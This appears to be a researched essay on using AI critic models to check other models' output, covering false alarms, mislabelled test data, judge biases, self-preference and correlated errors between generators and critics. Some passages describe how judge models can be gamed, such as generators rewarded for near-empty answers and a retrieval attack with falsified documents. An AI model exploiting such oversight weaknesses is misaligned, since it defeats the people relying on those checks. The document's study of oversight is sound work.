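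Running the critic several times catches more errors. The chance that o3 caught a given error rose from 18% in one run to 38% in four. But every run also adds false complaints. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error each time. After ten runs, someone would have about 100 issues to read for one critical error.

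Their tool, PAT, divides a paper into sections and spends more computation on the difficult ones. It then merges the reports and uses web search to catch invented material, such as references to theorems that don't exist. On 26 papers from Son and colleagues' collection, PAT found 26 of 29 errors, while a single request to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16. These figures are not comparable with o3's 21.1% because Jayaram and colleagues used only errors in equations and proofs, and their grading accepted different descriptions of the same error. They don't report precision for either method.

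Surveys of authors give a rough idea of how often PAT raises false alarms. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions to two computer science conferences, and 857 authors answered questions about it. Between 56% and 65%, depending on the conference, said that the comments were mostly or entirely grounded in fact, yet more than 90% found them mostly or very helpful. Authors can quickly dismiss a mistaken complaint because they know their own papers, whereas someone checking a stranger's biography would have to look up each complaint.

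Outdated knowledge also caused some of the reported errors, which Google tried to fix with better search. When checking facts, a critic with old training data might reject the true claim that Andy Burnham is Britain's prime minister.

### When the labels are wrong

A critic's measured error rate depends on the accuracy of the labels in the test. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact. Four language models compared each claim with its document. People reviewed a claim if a model disagreed with the human label and three further automatic checks found nothing wrong with the model's reasoning.

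They reviewed 344 claims in this way. The original label was wrong in 117 cases, the claim was ambiguous in 159, and the model was clearly mistaken in only 68. Most of the wrong labels marked supported claims as unsupported, so the test had counted critics' correct answers as errors. One ambiguous claim depended on whether "United" and "Red Devils" were the same football club. A model that linked both names to Manchester United accepted the claim, but a person who didn't know both names might reasonably reject it.

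Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking. The scores below are averages of the F1 for supported and unsupported claims:

| Critic | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck, a small detector | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| OpenAI's o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen 32B with reasoning | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
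| Llama 70B with reasoning | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck lost its high rank partly because it had agreed with the original labels on ambiguous claims more often than the others, scoring 30.9 on those claims compared with 9.4 for o1. But the procedure may also favour large models. The procedure could correct or remove a claim only if one of the four checking models had disagreed with the label, and models that reason like those four would tend to disagree with the same labels. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking, which reduces but doesn't eliminate this problem.

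About 16% of the sample was mislabelled or ambiguous. Seo and colleagues caution against applying this figure to the full datasets, because they filtered the sample and did not inspect every claim by hand. Still, small differences on LLM-AggreFact deserve little weight, including the 0.6 points that Yang and colleagues' detector gained in its second round of self-play.

Published false-alarm rates could be much too high for the best critics because some proofs labeled correct contain errors. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports on mathematical proofs that annotators had called correct but models had rejected. Most of the rejections by GPT-5 mini and stronger models identified critical errors that the annotators had missed, while many by smaller models were unwarranted. After experts had examined some of the complaints in their own test, Son and colleagues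 considered it unlikely that their false-alarm rates were much too high, but they tested older models.

### Critics swayed by presentation

A critic can reach the wrong verdict even with good evidence if it responds to how an answer looks. Studies of judge models have examined biases toward longer answers, answers in a particular position, and the judge's own writing. McAleese and colleagues warn that style also affects which critique human contractors prefer, which is one reason they used known bugs.

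A confident line of reasoning can also lead a critic to check the wrong thing. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer, a critic responds, and a judge decides whether to accept it. When critics endorsed a wrong answer, 85% to 100% of reviews found that the critic had adopted the proposer's framing instead of checking it. Judges made the same mistake on puzzles that require finding the rule behind a set of examples. They tested the proposed rule on the examples the proposer had worked through, but not on the remaining case.

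Suppose a biography says that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913, ten years after her 1903 physics prize. A critic that accepts the ten-year interval can add 10 to 1903, get 1913 and approve the date, even though the interval was eight years.

A model can reach a correct verdict without checking properly. Reviewers judged 30% to 75% of one weak model's correct rejections to be lucky, because the model had not done the work to justify them. Another model checked answers properly when it had only one side's case, but took shortcuts when it could read both the proposer's and the critic's opening statements. This supports asking the critic for its own answer before it sees anyone else's, as Chain-of-Verification does when it hides the draft.

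More computation can help a critic reject a false claim that sounds plausible. When checking one mathematics paper with a single request, Gemini accepted a false statement about a type of abstract space. PAT, which used more computation, constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem. A critic cannot construct a counterexample to a wrong date by reasoning, so it needs a source to check facts of that kind.

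Researchers also found in 2025 that some judge models could be led to approve answers with almost no content. A generator trained against such a judge could be rewarded without answering the question. Adding empty answers to a critic's test set is an easy way to detect this weakness.

### Reducing false alarms

One remedy is to require evidence for each complaint. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and told the critic to cite one whenever it objected. False alarms on answers without errors fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. Almost three false complaints about a correct answer is still a lot. A citation doesn't prove that a complaint is right, but it helps a person find the passage to check.

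Clearer instructions had a larger effect. Kumar and colleagues found that specifying what counted as an error removed about 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer, on average over the combinations they tried. Seo and colleagues found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt also improved almost every model they tested, raising o1's score from 85.4 to 88.7.

Other remedies had serious drawbacks. Kumar and colleagues had a critic that couldn't see the source look only for contradictions within an answer. Its false alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of errors it found also fell, from 65% to 30%. Asking a critic that could see the source to restate it before judging a summary lowered the critic's accuracy from 70.0% to 66.5% and increased its false alarms. On RAGTruth, a small model that only tests whether one text follows from another found as many errors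 as the language model and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on another set of summaries it flagged 92% of the correct ones, apparently because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

A critic could also abstain when it is unsure and leave the claim for someone to look up. This works only if the critic is less confident in its false complaints than in its correct ones. Son and colleagues found that models mostly reported very low confidence and that this confidence was a poor guide to their performance, so a confidence threshold would have helped little. Abstaining makes more sense when the claim itself is ambiguous, but not every test allows it. Seo and colleagues' test accepts only "supported" or "not supported".

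Checking the critic's complaints is more promising. Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the correct complaints and rejects 80% of the false ones. In the opening example, this raises the share of complaints that are correct from 47% to 80%. With the better generator, the share rises from 7.5% to only 27%. Both figures assume that the second check doesn't repeat the critic's mistakes. In the training game for biographies, the Wikipedia validator is the second check.

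A second report from the same critic is a weaker check. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment with formatting and length requirements, generators revised their answers three times. When they acted on every complaint from an informed critic, the share of requirements met rose from 85% to about 93%. When they acted only on complaints that appeared in two differently formatted reports, it reached 89%, about the same as with no critique. Requiring the two reports to agree seems to have discarded many useful complaints.

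Reducing false alarms doesn't always improve the revised text. When Kumar and colleagues asked the critic whether an answer met every requirement, rather than whether it was good, the share of satisfied requirements it wrongly objected to fell from 55% to 41%, but the revised answers were no better. When revisions addressed only the most serious complaint from a critic that couldn't see the requirements, the answers scored 3.8 points below the first drafts, instead of 10.1.

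## Errors that the generator and the critic share

Suppose a generator and a critic were both trained on texts that wrongly date Marie Curie's chemistry prize to 1913. The generator writes that year, and the critic approves it every time. The critic's approval makes the claim look better supported, although it adds no evidence.

### What counts as a shared blind spot

A shared blind spot is an error that the generator makes and the critic misses because both learned the same falsehood or lack the same knowledge. The critic can also miss an error for two other reasons. In an ordinary miss, the critic has the correct fact stored in its weights but fails to use it, perhaps because it focused on another sentence. In favouritism, the critic approves a claim because of who wrote it or how it is written, for example because the text resembles its own output.

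Extra questions can help to show why a critic accepted a false claim. Suppose it accepted the generator's claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913. If the critic also answers 1913 when asked for the year in a fresh prompt, it has the same error as the generator. If it answers 1911, the correct year, something else led it to accept the claim. If it then rejects the claim in plainer wording, the original style was probably the cause.

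A gap in knowledge is easier to expose than a false belief because a model that lacks a fact tends to give varying answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that an open model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at the same question. Two models with such a gap would seldom produce the same date, so a critic that answers the question before reading the draft would usually notice a conflict. A critic that only judges whether the draft's date sounds right could still accept it. If both models share a false belief, they give the same wrong date however the question is worded.

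### Why a second opinion counts as evidence

The case for a second model depends on the critic being usually right and making mistakes that are unrelated to the generator's. Suppose the generator is wrong on 10% of claims and the critic gives a wrong verdict on 20%. If these mistakes are independent, only 10% × 20% = 2% of all claims are false and approved by the critic.

But the critic can be right just as often and still be much less useful. If it fails on 60% of the claims that the generator gets wrong, 6% of all claims are false and approved. These are the results for 1,000 claims, with 200 wrong verdicts in both columns:

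| | Independent mistakes | Related mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims approved | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| True claims rejected | 180 of 900 | 140 of 900 |
| Errors among approved claims | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 60 of 820 (7.3%) |

The critic's overall accuracy is 80% in both cases, so accuracy alone can't show which kind of critic it is. The difference is the covariance, which measures how far the two models' failures coincide beyond chance:

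P(both fail) = p × q + covariance

covariance = ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here p is the generator's error rate, q is the critic's, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent. In the second column, the covariance is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 and the square root is 0.12, so ρ is about 0.33. This moderate correlation is enough to triple the number of undetected errors.

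A correlation between the two models' errors doesn't prove that they share a false belief, because some facts are harder than others for both models. Suppose half the claims concern famous people, where the generator is wrong 2% of the time and the critic 5%, and half concern obscure people, where the rates are 18% and 35%. The overall rates are 10% and 20%, so if failures were independent overall, 2% of claims would be false and approved. If they are independent only within each half, the figure is 3.2%. A critic that approves nearly everything would also miss most of the generator's errors without sharing any of its beliefs.

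A fairer test compares how often the critic misses this generator's errors with how often it misses errors from other sources. Cohen and colleagues' cross-examination experiment came close to this. GPT-3 usually caught more of the falsehoods it had written on request than of its own mistakes, but some of those falsehoods were absurd, so shared beliefs don't account for the whole difference.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

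Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched:

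| | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60.0% | 33.3% |

Comparison with the random baseline overstates the evidence that models think alike, because test writers deliberately include tempting wrong options. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. But if the generator and the critic choose the same wrong answer, the reason they chose it makes little difference to whether the critic catches the error.

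With the other measured factors held constant, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture, known only for the Hugging Face models, added 7.6 points. According to the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree 5.0 points more often than two average models on Hugging Face. On Helm the increase is 13.5 points, far more than the increase from sharing a company.

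The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not mean that a critic would miss 60% of a generator's errors. If the critic correctly answered half of the questions the generator got wrong, it would give the same wrong answer as the generator on 30% of them and a different wrong answer on 20%. On that 20%, it could still correctly object to the generator's answer, even though its own answer was also wrong.

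Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grading model overrated less accurate models because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong. A critic that works from memory has the same problem when it checks a stronger generator.

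### Similar models and favourable verdicts

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure called CAPA that removes this effect:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA measures how much more often two models agree than would be expected by chance. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, based on the probabilities they give to each option. Expected agreement is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would do so. On questions with four options, independent models with 80% and 70% accuracy would both be right 56% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 2% of the time, so expected agreement is 58%. If the observed agreement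 is 79%, it exceeds the expected agreement by 21 percentage points out of a possible 42, so CAPA is 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade free-text answers by 39 models from memory, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the pattern remained after accounting for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

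Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge without this preference would produce the same pattern, because it would accept any mistake it would have made itself. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

They also compared 130 models in five bands of accuracy, looking only at pairs from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. However, this comparison across models doesn't show that greater capability causes the similarity.

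Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 can recognise their own text to some extent. Models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, according to the summary in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025).

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes later studies that accounted for quality and still found that judges preferred models from their own family. It also describes other studies that link self-preference to perplexity, which suggests that a judge may favour text it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores changes to response style and training data as ways to reduce the preference. Such changes might help a critic that favours familiar prose, but they would not correct a false date in its weights.

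### Tests on newer models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This task is similar to checking whether a document supports a claim. The study treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

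All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about the items, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

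Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But the models' errors were still strongly correlated on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two models were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. With error rates of about 8%, this means that when one model was wrong, a second was also wrong roughly 60% of the time.

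Wrong labels could account for part of this. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and the judges make independent mistakes on 5% of the pairs. The judges would appear to err together on most of the mislabelled pairs, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of labels at random hardly changed the correlation, but that result is for small judges that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. When a judge is right 92% of the time, mislabelled pairs make up a much larger share of its apparent errors.

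### Questions without answer options

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how often models share errors, because two models that don't know the answer have only a few wrong options to choose from. On an open-ended question about a year, they could give any of dozens of wrong answers.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on open questions that required numerical estimates. The models' errors had correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases, so the models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause. But estimating a quantity is different from recalling a date, and a shared method of estimation could produce the same bias in every model.

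*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar result in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the prediction errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters typically range from 0.1 to 0.3.

*HalluScore* (2026) measured how often two models hallucinated on the same factual questions. The overlap was 69.8% for two Qwen models and 65.8% for two DeepSeek models, but often below 35% between GPT-5 and other models. GPT-5 also hallucinated less, which alone leaves less room for overlap. The measure doesn't show whether two models gave the same false answer, which is when a critic would miss the error.

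In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to provide stock-index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and to distinguish correct values from altered ones. Both models did worse on older events and on subjects with little coverage, such as lottery numbers. Shared gaps make it more likely that one model will miss the other's errors, but they don't by themselves mean that both would give the same false value.

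Not all errors are shared, however. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), 1,489 of 2,925 questions were missed by at least one of eight model settings, but only 10 were missed by all eight. In those 10, a familiar association suggested a wrong answer that a condition in the question ruled out. Different models can therefore correct many of each other's errors, at least when someone can tell which of them is right.

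### A critic from another company

Using a critic from another company, as Microsoft does when Claude reviews a draft by GPT, should reduce self-preference. It does less to make errors independent. These are the average error correlations in three of the studies, including *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping products:

| | Same developer | Different developers |
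|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main test | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Only *SynthAVE* found a large difference. Its 21 judges were combinations of models and prompts, so some of the pairs from one developer may be the same model with different prompts. In Kohli's test, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The correlation was 0.60 between Claude and Gemini and 0.59 between GPT-4o and Claude.

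A second company's model can still be useful as a critic. A correlation of 0.4 leaves many errors that only one of the two models makes, and the critic can be more accurate or have better search tools. But the fact that a critic comes from another company is only weak evidence that it will catch this particular generator's mistakes.

### Panels of critics

A panel of several models is a natural extension, but correlated errors limit what each new member adds. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues both use a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that n judges are worth:

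effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With Kohli's average correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, but it did worse than its best member on two similar tests. But finding the best member requires labelled examples. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* counted as only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed each judge alone. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also reports that agreement among different models can identify sound reasoning better than a trained reward model. It found a few problems on which four models agreed on a wrong answer. In one, all four gave an energy per mole when the answer key expected it per gram.

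Weaker models can make a panel's errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel from 1.9 effective votes to 3.8, and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. The added independence came partly from the small models making many errors that the leading ones didn't, which is a poor reason to include them.

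Weighting the votes by how correlated the judges are hasn't solved the problem either. Hossain and colleagues tried two such methods on eight sets of claims from LLM-AggreFact, and neither was more precise than a simple majority vote on the combined sets.

Agreement among repeated answers from a single model is even weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers to each of many graduate-level science questions. On questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

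Letting the models talk to each other can make shared errors worse, because their later answers are no longer independent. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of small models sometimes confidently agreed on false claims.

### Different training data and outside evidence

If models share errors because they trained on the same text, a critic trained on different text should catch more of the generator's errors. None of these studies tested this by training otherwise identical models on different collections of text, and few developers publish what their models trained on. Changing only the later stages of training seems to do little. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further as judges, the average correlation between their errors fell only from 0.174 to 0.153.

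Even when a fact has changed, training a critic on newer data might not stop it from accepting the old answer. Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts and then replaced them with updated versions. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the old one and the new one. A critic could therefore name Andy Burnham as Britain's prime minister and still approve a draft that names Keir Starmer.

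The same experiments offer some support for critics that work from memory. While learning a new fact, the models could recognise it before they could produce it, and when training moved on to other material, they lost the ability to recognise it more slowly than the ability to produce it. A critic may therefore catch an error that comes from a gap in the generator's knowledge, even if it has seen the fact no more often than the generator has. This advantage disappears if both models have learned the wrong answer.

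Giving the critic outside evidence is a more direct remedy, because the critic can then reject 1913 even if its weights favour that year. Kohli's results suggest that models also misread evidence in similar ways, so some shared errors would remain.

The generator and the critic can also make the same error because they rely on the same source. In an experiment in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), three models from different companies received only documents that an attacker had falsified. The models agreed almost completely and were wrong 99% of the time. Giving the critic sources that the generator didn't choose would reduce this risk.

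### Why an adversarial game can keep a false belief

Suppose the correct year is 1911, but a generator writes 1913 in 80% of its drafts and 1911 in the other 20%, and the critic strongly favours 1913. If the critic's verdict is the only reward, training penalises the correct year and rewards the wrong one until the generator writes 1913 every time. The critic doesn't change either, because nothing in the game marks its verdict as a mistake, so the two models reach an equilibrium that contains a false claim.

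Making the critic more aggressive doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. It would object to more claims, but there would still be no way to tell from the game which objections were right. Goel and colleagues found a related limit when they trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger models improved less when their mistakes were similar to those of the weaker models, presumably because the labels contained less new information.

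A validator, such as the Wikipedia lookup in *RLAC*, changes what the game rewards, because the critic now gains by objecting to 1913.

But the validator rules only on claims that the critic has picked, so the errors in which both models are most confident are the least likely to reach it. A critic that is highly confident in 1913 will usually pick something else. With ten biographies and four complaints about each, the critic has 40 chances per round to name the year. If 1% of its complaints do so, the error has a 33% chance of coming up in that round. If only 0.01% do, the chance is 0.4%.

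Looking up a random sample of the claims that the critic approved would avoid this problem and measure how much the two models' errors overlap. With the error rates in the earlier example, 200 lookups would find about 5 false claims if the models' errors were independent, and about 15 if the critic missed 60% of the generator's errors.
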